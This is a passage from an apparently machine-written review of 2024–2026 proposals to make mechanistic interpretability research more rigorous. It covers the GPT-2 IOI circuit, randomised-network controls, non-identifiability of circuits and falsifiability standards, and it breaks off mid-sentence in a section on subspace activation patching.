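# Proposals to make interpretability research more rigorous, 2024 to 2026

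## What interpretability claims look like and how the reform proposals arose

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. Developers design the training process, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that explains a network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts and their causal roles. From 2024 to 2026, researchers published a series of position papers arguing that the field accepts its explanations too easily. They called for practices common in other sciences: registering hypotheses in advance, stating what would make an explanation fail, running statistical tests, comparing results against standard baselines (simpler methods run on the same task) and using shared benchmarks.

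### A worked example: the IOI circuit

One of the best-known explanations in the field concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in a text to another. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average gap of 3.56 between the two raw scores (the "logit difference").

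Wang and colleagues proposed that the model solves the task in three steps: it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned these steps to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" has appeared before, others turn the attention of later heads away from "John", and a third group, the "name movers", copies "Mary" to the output. Researchers call this a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a given behaviour.

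They found the heads with a form of activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. They ran the model on the sentence about Mary and John, ran it again on a similar sentence with three unrelated names, and put one head's activation from the second run into the first. If the preference for "Mary" shrank, that head had carried information used in the task. Their version, path patching, replaces activations only along chosen connections, and they used it to work backwards from the output.

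The usual test of whether the 26 heads are the right ones is faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the network computes. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over the unrelated-name sentences, which removes information about who is who, and measured the logit difference again. It fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87% of the full model's performance.

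A high faithfulness score alone proves rather little. If a model contains two copies of a mechanism and either one suffices, a researcher who finds one copy will get a perfect score but only half of the explanation. Something similar happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers, performance dropped by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. They therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when both lose the same heads. If *F*(*M*) is the average logit difference of the full model and *F*(*C*) is that of the circuit, the gap |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of heads in the circuit. The gap was small for random sets, but it reached 3.09, nearly the whole original effect, when a search picked heads one by one to make it as large as possible. The circuit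 thus failed the hardest test the team set for it. A cruder circuit with no backup heads did about as well on faithfulness and about as badly under that search. To its credit, the team reported all of these results.

They also tested the prediction that, if the model works by detecting repeated names, mentioning Mary twice should cause errors. When they inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. With an extra mention of John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues conceded that a person could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

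### Probes, features and steering

Patching supports claims about where in a network a behaviour comes from. The reformers have three other kinds of claim in view as well.

A probe is a small model trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. A researcher might feed film reviews to a language model, record the activations in one layer, and train a probe to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones. If the probe succeeds on new reviews, the researcher would claim that the layer encodes sentiment. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) identify a weakness of this method in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which is that probes detect correlations. The network may hold the information without ever using it. In the IOI case, a probe that could detect which name occurs twice would not show whether any later head depends on that signal. Researchers needed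 patching to show that some do.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a model trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. For example, they might label a feature "refusal" if it is active when a chat model turns down a dangerous request. Such labels can be valid only for the kind of data used to find them. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a refusal feature that was identified on chat-formatted text but failed to carry over when the same model read ordinary web text. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) applies sparse-feature analysis to GPT-2 small on the IOI task, chosen because the model gets some prompts right and others wrong.

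Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a chosen direction to its activations. If a direction is correctly labelled as refusal, adding it while the model answers a harmless question should make the model decline. Researchers act on the model and observe the result, which makes steering look like the most direct of the four kinds of evidence. However, Lee and colleagues note that the effect can vary widely from one input to the next, and sometimes the intervention does nothing or changes something else.

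### Exploration and confirmation

Much of the dispute depends on a distinction from the methodology of psychology. Exploratory research generates hypotheses, often out of curiosity and from existing data, while confirmatory research tests hypotheses that the researcher has already fixed. According to *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data*, both are legitimate, and the problem arises when a researcher explores the data, forms a hypothesis that fits, and reports it as though it had come first. The usual statistical tests then lose their meaning. This practice is called HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), and it need not be dishonest, as *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* lists hindsight bias among its causes.

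Most of the IOI work was exploration in this sense. Wang and colleagues traced effects back from the output and named groups of heads after what they saw them do. Their work on sentences with a second "Mary" is closer to confirmation, because they derived the prediction from the circuit and it concerned a kind of sentence they had not used to find the circuit. Readers of a finished paper often cannot tell which parts were exploration and which were confirmation. Pre-registration is meant to fix that by having researchers publicly record their hypotheses, analyses and decision rules, with a date, before they see the data.

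*A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* points out that people tend to merge two separate questions, whether the hypothesis came before the data and whether the researcher planned the analysis. A researcher can plan an analysis in detail without having any hypothesis about its result.

### The precedent

These remedies are older than the proposals to reform interpretability. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies from three prominent journals. The replicators judged 39% of their attempts successful, and the effects were on average about half the original size. If all the original effects had been real, at least 89% should have held up, according to a 2023 review by Korbmacher, Azevedo and colleagues, *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. Including 207 other replications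 raises the success rate to 64%.

Psychologists responded by pre-registering studies and by pooling participants across many laboratories to get larger samples. Journals introduced registered reports, in which reviewers judge the study plan and the journal accepts the paper in principle before any results exist. Registered reports publish more negative results than ordinary articles. However, a randomised trial of badges that reward authors for open practices found no evidence that the badges increased data sharing.

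In a 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations, and a standard analysis reported that parts of its brain responded. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from this study. The false result came from multiple comparisons. A scan yields thousands of small volumes of tissue, and an analyst who tests 10,000 of them at the 5% level should expect around 500 false positives. Analysts can correct for this by tightening the threshold according to the number of tests, but they still have other choices to make. Korbmacher and colleagues recount that when 70 teams later tested the same nine hypotheses on one brain-imaging dataset, no two teams prepared the data in the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions.

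The evidence that reforms worked in brain imaging is less clear than the reformers' citations suggest. Yeung (2018), in *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies*, checked 388 papers from 2017 and found that 95.6% corrected for multiple comparisons, leaving 4.4% uncorrected. Earlier surveys, covering papers from 2007 to 2012, had put the uncorrected share at 41%, 19% or 6%, depending on which papers they sampled, so the improvement may be very large or almost nothing. The median study had 33 subjects, against 28.5 in a survey of papers from 2015. About half of the studies that used the most popular kind of correction still set a looser threshold than methodologists recommend, or did not report one. Yeung concluded that statistical practice had hardly changed since the early 2010s, which is a discouraging precedent for trying to reform interpretability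 by publishing recommendations.

### Who asked for what, 2020 to 2026

Doshi-Velez and Kim had already asked for more rigour in interpretability in 2017, as had Lipton in 2018. Leavitt and Morcos repeated the call in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), asking above all for hypotheses that an experiment could refute. In 2023, Stephen Casper called for researchers to ground their claims with the rigour of engineering.

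More proposals appeared in 2024. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) presented *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* at the machine-learning conference ICML. They complained that many studies find a component with a causal effect on behaviour and then treat its location as the mechanism. They wanted a full explanation to cover what the system computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and the parts that carry the algorithm out. As a cautionary example, they cited factual recall, where researchers had located layers that carry facts but could not reliably change the facts by editing those layers. Bereska and Gavves asked that year for well-defined metrics, standard benchmarks and testbeds. Shi and colleagues recast the criteria for a good circuit as formal hypothesis tests. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores shift with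 seemingly trivial choices about how to disable components. In the same year, however, Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic published a defence of qualitative research.

The broadest request came in January 2025 from Sharkey and colleagues, a large group with members at Apollo Research, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They divided reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, describe what each part does, and validate the descriptions. On validation, they wrote that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" and that a description of a component should count as a hypothesis until it has yielded good predictions about the network.

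Sharkey and colleagues listed several ways to check an explanation. Researchers can use it to predict how a component will respond to new inputs or what will happen when the component is disabled, to explain odd failures, or to build a replacement part by hand and see whether the network still works. They can also test their method on a toy network whose algorithm is already known. The most demanding check is to use the explanation to achieve an engineering goal at least as well as rival methods do, on tasks that were not chosen to suit the method. Interpretability tools had not proved consistently useful in such comparisons. Without such comparisons, they warned, the field may drift towards methods that work only in the best case.

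In their list of open questions, Sharkey and colleagues turn this into three requests. They asked for standardised baselines and benchmarks on realistic tasks where the true answer is known, a set of stress tests that would reliably expose "interpretability illusions" (explanations that look convincing and later turn out false), and evaluations that score a method on its average and worst cases. The IOI paper shows why the last request matters. Its 87% faithfulness is an average over sentences, while the 3.09 gap comes from a deliberate search for the worst set of heads, and the two figures give very different impressions of the same circuit. Sharkey and colleagues left the design of the tests to others, and acknowledged that researchers skip validation because it takes a great deal of time and mental effort. One way to reduce this effort is for the whole field to study a few shared "model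 organisms" in depth, as biologists do with fruit flies, although methods tuned on small models may then fail on the large ones that matter for safety.

Most later papers each took up one part of this agenda. In December 2025 *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* called for uncertainty estimates and comparisons with randomised networks. In May 2026 Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* took econometrics as its model and asked researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Lee and colleagues wanted claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, so that interpretability could be used to evaluate models. In July 2026 *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* offered a checklist that includes falsifiable claims and tests of faithfulness, and acknowledged that no single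 paper might meet every item.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods were not comparable. The paper proposes a new public platform for continuous review, which would collect the replications, criticisms and negative results now scattered across forums and chat servers. The platform's guidelines would develop through practice and be modeled on the reporting rules that biologists adopted for gene-expression experiments.

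In August 2026 the debate returned to GPT-2 small and the IOI task with *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026). The paper addressed the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. If a provider files a circuit in that documentation, a second analyst with the same model and the same tool should arrive at a compatible account. Mahale proposed treating such evidence as fit to file only when a large enough share of all defensible analyses, never less than 80%, leads to the same statement.

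## The argument that current evidence cannot tell true explanations from false ones

The central argument for reform has three premises. The first is that standard methods return plausible explanations even for networks that contain no relevant mechanism. The second is that when there is a mechanism, several incompatible explanations often fit it equally well. The third is that researchers usually report their results in a way that hides both problems. If these premises are true, a good score is only weak evidence that a plausible explanation is true, because a false one could easily have scored as well. The argument does not show how many published explanations are false.

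### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

The salmon in the 2009 brain scan was dead, so the response found in the analysis had to be an error. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same reasoning to neural networks. In the paper's narrow sense, a "dead salmon" is a case where researchers run a complete analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

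The paper's simplest demonstration uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The team fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and summarised each layer by its principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. They tested whether each component correlated with the review being favourable. Some correlations passed the usual 5% significance threshold, so a careless reader would conclude that the untrained network represents sentiment in those components. A simple probe trained on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

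The team point out that the correlations are an easy case, because they disappear once an analyst corrects for multiple comparisons. The team left out that correction on purpose, to copy the mistake in the salmon study. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. A stricter threshold does not remove those effects, so the team call for comparisons with randomised networks.

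A probe can extract information from a network with random weights because the network still responds differently to different words. A review containing "awful" leaves traces that a probe can learn to use, but this does not show that the network itself computes sentiment. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drive the output, can also look sensible after someone randomises the weights, and sparse autoencoders find apparently interpretable features in untrained models.

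*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that causal abstraction can fail in the same way, even though it changes something inside the network and observes the effect. Causal abstraction is an influential method for testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. For the IOI task, the paper's candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABAB, the algorithm answers B. Otherwise, it answers A.

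To test this, a researcher applies an "alignment map", a reversible function that re-describes the network's activations in new coordinates, and assigns some of these coordinates to the variable. The researcher runs the network on two sentences, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, and converts the result back into ordinary activations. If the network implements the algorithm, it should answer as though the name order had changed. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps that give the predicted answer.

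Everything depends on how complicated the alignment map may be. Researchers normally allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction of this kind, there is a perfect alignment between any network and any algorithm for the task, given five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
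- some setting of each layer's activations can produce any given output;
- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Roughly, if the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently elaborate map can do the algorithm's work itself.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not solve the task. The team used models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a small neural network as the alignment map, the team reached 100% accuracy on IOI in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest models learn the task, even with full training.

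The accuracy of linear maps, by contrast, rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end of training. The non-linear maps also failed when the test sentences used names absent from the sentences used to fit the maps. Sutter and colleagues compare the theorem's perfect map to extreme overfitting. So the theorem does not refute ordinary causal abstraction, but it shows how much that method depends on the assumption that networks store information linearly. There is evidence that some networks do not, and the team admit that they cannot formally justify their preference for linear maps.

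### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that people tend to lump together as fragility. It treats an explanation *e* as a simplified model that answers questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain head were switched off. For a question *q*, let *N*(*q*) be the network's real answer and *S*(*q*) the answer that the explanation gives, and let *D* measure the difference between them. The error of the explanation is then the average

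*L*(*e*) = E[*D*(*N*(*q*), *S*(*q*))]

over all the questions that the researcher cares about.

Estimation error comes from calculating this average on limited data, so the best-looking explanation may change with the sample, the random seed or the settings. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a high error, as would happen if researchers allowed only linear features but the network stored the property nonlinearly. Non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the most fundamental of the four, means several incompatible explanations share the lowest error. The last failure is a mismatch between measurement and claim, as when someone offers a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment. The BERT demonstration combines this mismatch with estimation error.

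A mismatch can also occur when the evidence comes from an intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied a small language model that could answer multiple-choice questions about capital cities, and picked out 12 neurons whose removal did particular harm. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin in favour of the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. When Yavuz instead gave the 12 neurons the values they take on questions about other countries, the answers barely changed. The neurons put out nearly the same value whatever the question, so there was no sign that they carried anything specific to one capital, such as Paris, although many researchers would take the 27% drop as good evidence that they hold knowledge about capitals.

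### A circuit with two routes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces non-identifiability to two sources, and its toy example can illustrate both. A tiny network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, *A* and *B*, each copy *X*, and the output is 1 if either is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*, and either part alone would be enough to produce it.

Suppose a researcher only records activations, and *A* and *B* always have the same value in the recorded data. A probe that reads *X* from *A*, one that reads it from *B*, and one that averages the two will all predict *X* perfectly. They would disagree only if *A* and *B* differed. This problem, where many models fit the data equally well, is called underspecification. It mainly affects methods that predict without intervening, and the usual remedy is to restrict which models are allowed.

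Now suppose the researcher looks for a circuit and tests each candidate for faithfulness by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit with *A* alone passes, as do the circuit with *B* alone and the circuit with both. This time the problem lies in the network, which contains two causes that are each sufficient, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because the researcher then rejects the only complete circuit and has to choose between two incomplete ones of equal standing.

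What does help is a harder question. If the researcher sets the input to 0 and forces one part to 1, the candidates make different predictions:

| Candidate | Passes the faithfulness test | Output with *X* = 0 and *A* forced to 1 | Output with *X* = 0 and *B* forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A* alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| *B* alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| *A* and *B* | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The real network | n/a | 1 | 1 |

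If some candidate answers every question correctly, adding questions can shrink the set of candidates that fit perfectly but never enlarge it. The questions to add are obvious in this example, but in a large network the redundant routes may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them.

### How many explanations fit

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search exhaustively, or nearly so, for candidate explanations. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, a function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The goal is to find which simpler logic gates the network uses to do this, and where they are.

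They tried both strategies that researchers use on larger models. The first is to find a circuit that performs the task by itself and then interpret its neurons. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. The second strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map one or the other onto the neurons with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, so they could not use this score to choose between the two.

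The totals are a little inflated as a measure of disagreement, because the team count a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection as two, and treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But two different algorithms still got perfect scores, and that result does not depend on the counting method.

The problem also grew with network size. When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so networks trained on more tasks may have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that these toy networks differ drastically from language models,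 but they think anyone who expects the problem to vanish at scale should show why.

In GPT-2, very different circuits can perform the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for a circuit that performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time. After 20 searches, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in all of them.

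The results of Chen and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that no part of the model is indispensable for the task. Three of the shared connections alone get 86.7% of the sentences right. When the team banned all three, they could no longer find a circuit that scored above 80% on the whole task. The search succeeded only after they split the sentences by name order and treated each half as a separate task. GPT-2 seems to have a small common core for IOI as researchers usually define it.

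Two circuits that look different may also be versions of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires copying an earlier token (a word or piece of a word), using tokens of varying rarity. Circuits found with rare tokens looked different from those found with common ones. Yet connections specific to one rarity group also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team argues that the search picks one of many interchangeable versions of a single mechanism. As a check, they trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Mahale, however, ran a functional test on the conflicting circuits in his own study and found that they were not interchangeable.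 Researchers therefore need to test in each case whether a second circuit is a rival explanation.

Yavuz's second experiment suggests that whether separate sets of neurons can each change a model's answer may depend on how confident the model was in that answer. The experiment was inspired by the interpretability company Goodfire, which had changed a language model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba" by disabling 18 neurons. Yavuz produced similar changes in three small models by patching groups of 12 neurons, then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 questions where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its original answer, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the cutoff between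 less and more confident after seeing some of the data, and calls the pattern exploratory.

### What the usual reports leave out

The claim that ordinary reporting hides these problems has less support than the other two premises, because it rests on examples rather than a count of papers. The examples are fairly persuasive, though. Researchers speak of "the IOI circuit", as though there could be only one. They usually report interchange-intervention accuracy as a single number with no margin of error. In its public account of the *Lion King* experiment, Goodfire included a comparison with random neurons but, according to Yavuz, did not explain how it chose 18 neurons or whether fewer would have worked.

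Scoring rules can also make a circuit look more accurate than it is. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, including connections that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over a test that keeps only the chosen connections. However, Wang and colleagues published the tests that their IOI circuit failed, so not all researchers leave out unfavorable results.

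Some tests give weaker evidence than others. A good score supports an explanation only to the extent that the score would probably have been lower if the explanation were false. Faithfulness scores and flexible alignment maps often provide weak evidence by this standard. A surprising prediction that comes true is stronger evidence, so the argument has much less force against explanations that have made such predictions.

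### Would better methods be enough?

Some researchers see these failures as defects of particular methods, which better methods will fix. *Certified Circuits* (2026) fits this view. It notes that swapping the examples of a concept for equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit, and it offers guarantees of stability. These guarantees address estimation error, but a stable method may still return the same answer each time when many others are possible.

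ACDC, for example, is a widely used automated method that finds circuits by working backwards through the network and removing connections that make little difference. With fixed settings it is largely deterministic, but Chen and colleagues got different circuits by changing only the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads within each layer. Of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one run, only 174 appeared in all of them.

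Still, the reply is partly right, since more demanding tests do reduce the range of explanations that pass. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits had to pick the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. They attribute this to the search keeping connections that the task does not need, but the two-route circuit would also lead us to expect it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many past improvements, such as limits on the complexity of probes, were statistical remedies introduced one at a time, and on that view better methods and statistical reform are largely the same project.

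### Does a network have one true algorithm?

A realist would say that a network runs one particular algorithm, even if it is hard to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a version of this view in *A mathematical philosophy of explanations in mechanistic interpretability*. They hold that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. The dead salmon paper replies that a realist still needs evidence that singles out the true algorithm. This seems right, because choosing between explanations would be just as hard if realism were true.

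*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem of Sutter and colleagues and its implication that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm for its task. But it denies that all these algorithms explain the network's behaviour, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match in the same way that two faces do, and we explain this by saying that the child has learned a general method for comparing relations. The child should then be able to do the same with arrows. If the child can't, the explanation was too broad. The alignment maps that did not work on unfamiliar names failed a test of this kind.

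Having several explanations of the same network is sometimes harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail, so a single circuit can have several. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different entities but make identical predictions. They also acknowledge that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But even that person has a problem if two explanations agree on every input tested so far and disagree about the next one.

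### Can simplicity decide?

Scientists often prefer the simpler of two theories that fit the evidence equally well. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to make such preferences precise for interpretability. They were responding to two studies of the same algorithmic task that proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, with no agreed way to choose between them. Their framework uses "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

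The simplicity of an explanation can be measured by the number of entities it posits, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it, and these measures may rank the same explanations differently. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they questioned whether one extra node is reason enough to reject a completely different explanation. In the two-route circuit, preferring simpler explanations leads to the wrong answers.

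Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be hard to vary, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*), where *k* measures complexity, so that no small edit would improve the balance between fit and simplicity. This penalises explanations that fit the data only because they are repeatedly patched. But a function can have many local maxima, so several rival explanations could all be hard to vary.

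Their most promising criterion is fruitfulness, the probability that an explanation assigns to data that was unavailable when it was proposed. Explanations that fit the existing data equally well can still predict different results in the next experiment, as *A* alone and *B* alone do when someone forces *A* to 1. To use this criterion, researchers have to say what their explanation predicts, and which results would count against it, before they run the experiment.

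## Falsification criteria and stated causal assumptions

Lee and colleagues count a claim as falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could, in principle, prove it wrong. This standard is easy to meet. For example, the claim that GPT-2 small has a head that attends to names is falsifiable, even though a test is unlikely to prove it wrong.

A severe test of a claim is one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. Vilas and colleagues borrow the idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and ask researchers to consider how likely their method is to reveal that a mechanism is absent. Flexible alignment maps are not at all likely to reveal this, since they reached 100% accuracy on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in networks with random weights.

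A validation score, such as the IOI circuit's 87% faithfulness, measures how well an explanation performs under conditions that the researcher takes for granted. A sensitivity analysis changes one of those conditions and checks whether the conclusion still holds. For example, a researcher might set the heads outside the circuit to zero instead of to their average, and then recalculate the faithfulness score. A claim can be falsifiable, score well and hold under small changes to the method even if no one has run a test that it was likely to fail.

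### From vague hypotheses to risky ones

Leavitt and Morcos called for falsifiable hypotheses because they thought the field relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. Saliency maps were one of their two main examples. Adebayo and colleagues had shown in 2018 that many of these maps closely resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. People find edges meaningful, so the maps looked right. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had found that people who saw such maps were no better at predicting a network's answers. Leavitt and Morcos therefore advised researchers to be more sceptical of a picture the more intuitive it feels.

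They then strengthened, step by step, a vague hypothesis about feature-selective neurons, which respond mainly to one kind of thing, such as curves.

- **Very weak:** Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" could mean almost anything.
- **Weak:** If selectivity is important, we should find selective neurons. This could turn out false, but some such neurons may exist by chance or without mattering.
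- **Average:** If selectivity is necessary for the best accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy.
- **Strong:** Removing neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. If the network relies more on patterns spread across many neurons, removing such a pattern should do more damage than removing single neurons.

The strong version is better mainly because it includes a rival hypothesis that predicts a different result. But it has a weakness that Leavitt and Morcos point out elsewhere in the paper. Removing a neuron from a trained network shows what happens when the network loses something it had learned to rely on, not that networks need to learn such neurons. When Leavitt and Morcos trained networks with a penalty on selectivity for particular classes of image, the networks performed well without that selectivity,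 and some improved. So if the strong hypothesis failed its test, either the hypothesis or the assumption that removal measures importance could be wrong.

Vilas and colleagues applied the same demand to mechanisms in language models. Their example is how a model completes "The capital of France is". The hypothesis is that the MLP layers in the middle of the network, which process each position in the text separately, work like a lookup table in which one set of weights recognises "France" and a matching set brings up facts about France. It predicts that some vectors in the first set should respond strongly to "France", and that their partners in the second set should make related words more likely. Vilas and colleagues add that these predictions should differ from what one would expect of an untrained model, and that researchers should check whether another plausible mechanism predicts the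 same thing. They also want researchers to try their methods on systems whose design they already know, to see whether the methods can reject a false hypothesis.

Lee and colleagues tie each of their three standards to a use. Falsifiable claims help people debug a known fault, reproducible ones help them detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, and predictive ones help them find failures before users do. In their running example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "el", and a researcher finds a neuron that causes this choice. In the data used to interpret the neuron, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron might represent "doctor", which would suggest bias, or "male", which would not. Repeating the analysis on similar data will give the same ambiguous result. A sentence about a male nurse would help, because the neuron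 should activate on it if it represents "male" but not if it represents "doctor".

They rate four families of methods against the three standards:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Concept bottleneck models base their output on concepts chosen by experts. The "yes" for these models makes sense because an expert can correct a concept and see whether the output improves, as happened with a model that graded arthritis in knee X-rays. The "no" for the reproducibility of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also has some support, since their features depend on their training data.

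The table is otherwise hard to defend. Lee and colleagues give no rule for assigning the ratings and leave out activation patching. They define falsifiability as a property of claims, and the same probe can support a vague claim or a precise one. Reproducibility is also less reassuring than the table implies, since a probe might read sentiment from an untrained BERT model every time.

### "Validation is not identification"

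Lin and Liu start from the problem that the strong hypothesis left open, which is that a causal conclusion depends on assumptions as well as results. Economists face the same problem when they compare the wages of people who took a training course with those of people who did not. The difference measures the effect of the course only if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, nothing else that affects wages also influenced who enrolled. This is an identification assumption, a condition that must hold for a measured effect to support a particular causal claim. Economists cannot confirm it from the wage data alone, so they are expected to state it and argue for it.

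According to Lin and Liu, interpretability researchers tend to skip this step. They measure what changed when they intervened, and report the number as though it also explained why that change picks out one mechanism. Lin and Liu call this "validation metric substitution". None of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section on identification assumptions. They list the most common assumptions for each method:

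| Method | Usual score | What a causal claim may also assume |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the output after a patch | The chosen components include every causal route (circuit completeness). The patch does not switch on a route that is normally inactive (pathway exclusivity). The score reflects the behaviour of interest (metric sufficiency). |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is active | The dictionary matches the network's own features. Each feature is indivisible and stands for one concept. No causally relevant feature is missing. |
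| Causal abstraction | Interchange-intervention accuracy | The match between network and algorithm holds under intervention. The search has found a real match and not a statistical accident. |
| Probing with ablation | Drop in performance after removal | The property sits in single neurons or a small subspace. The removal erases all of it. The change in behaviour reflects that property. |

The slogan's central point is right. A patch can have a large effect through a route that the model does not normally use, and a larger effect would not make the explanation any truer. But not every claim needs every assumption on the list. Someone who says only that a head contributes to the answer does not have to assume that the circuit is complete. The first assumption listed for causal abstraction nearly restates the conclusion. An assumption can also become a score, as when Wang and colleagues found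 a way to measure completeness.

### A patch that opened a new route

The best evidence for the importance of pathway exclusivity comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* They studied a finer kind of activation patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If **v** is a direction of length 1, and *p* and *p′* are the amounts of **v** in the original activation **h** and in the one from the other input, the patched activation is

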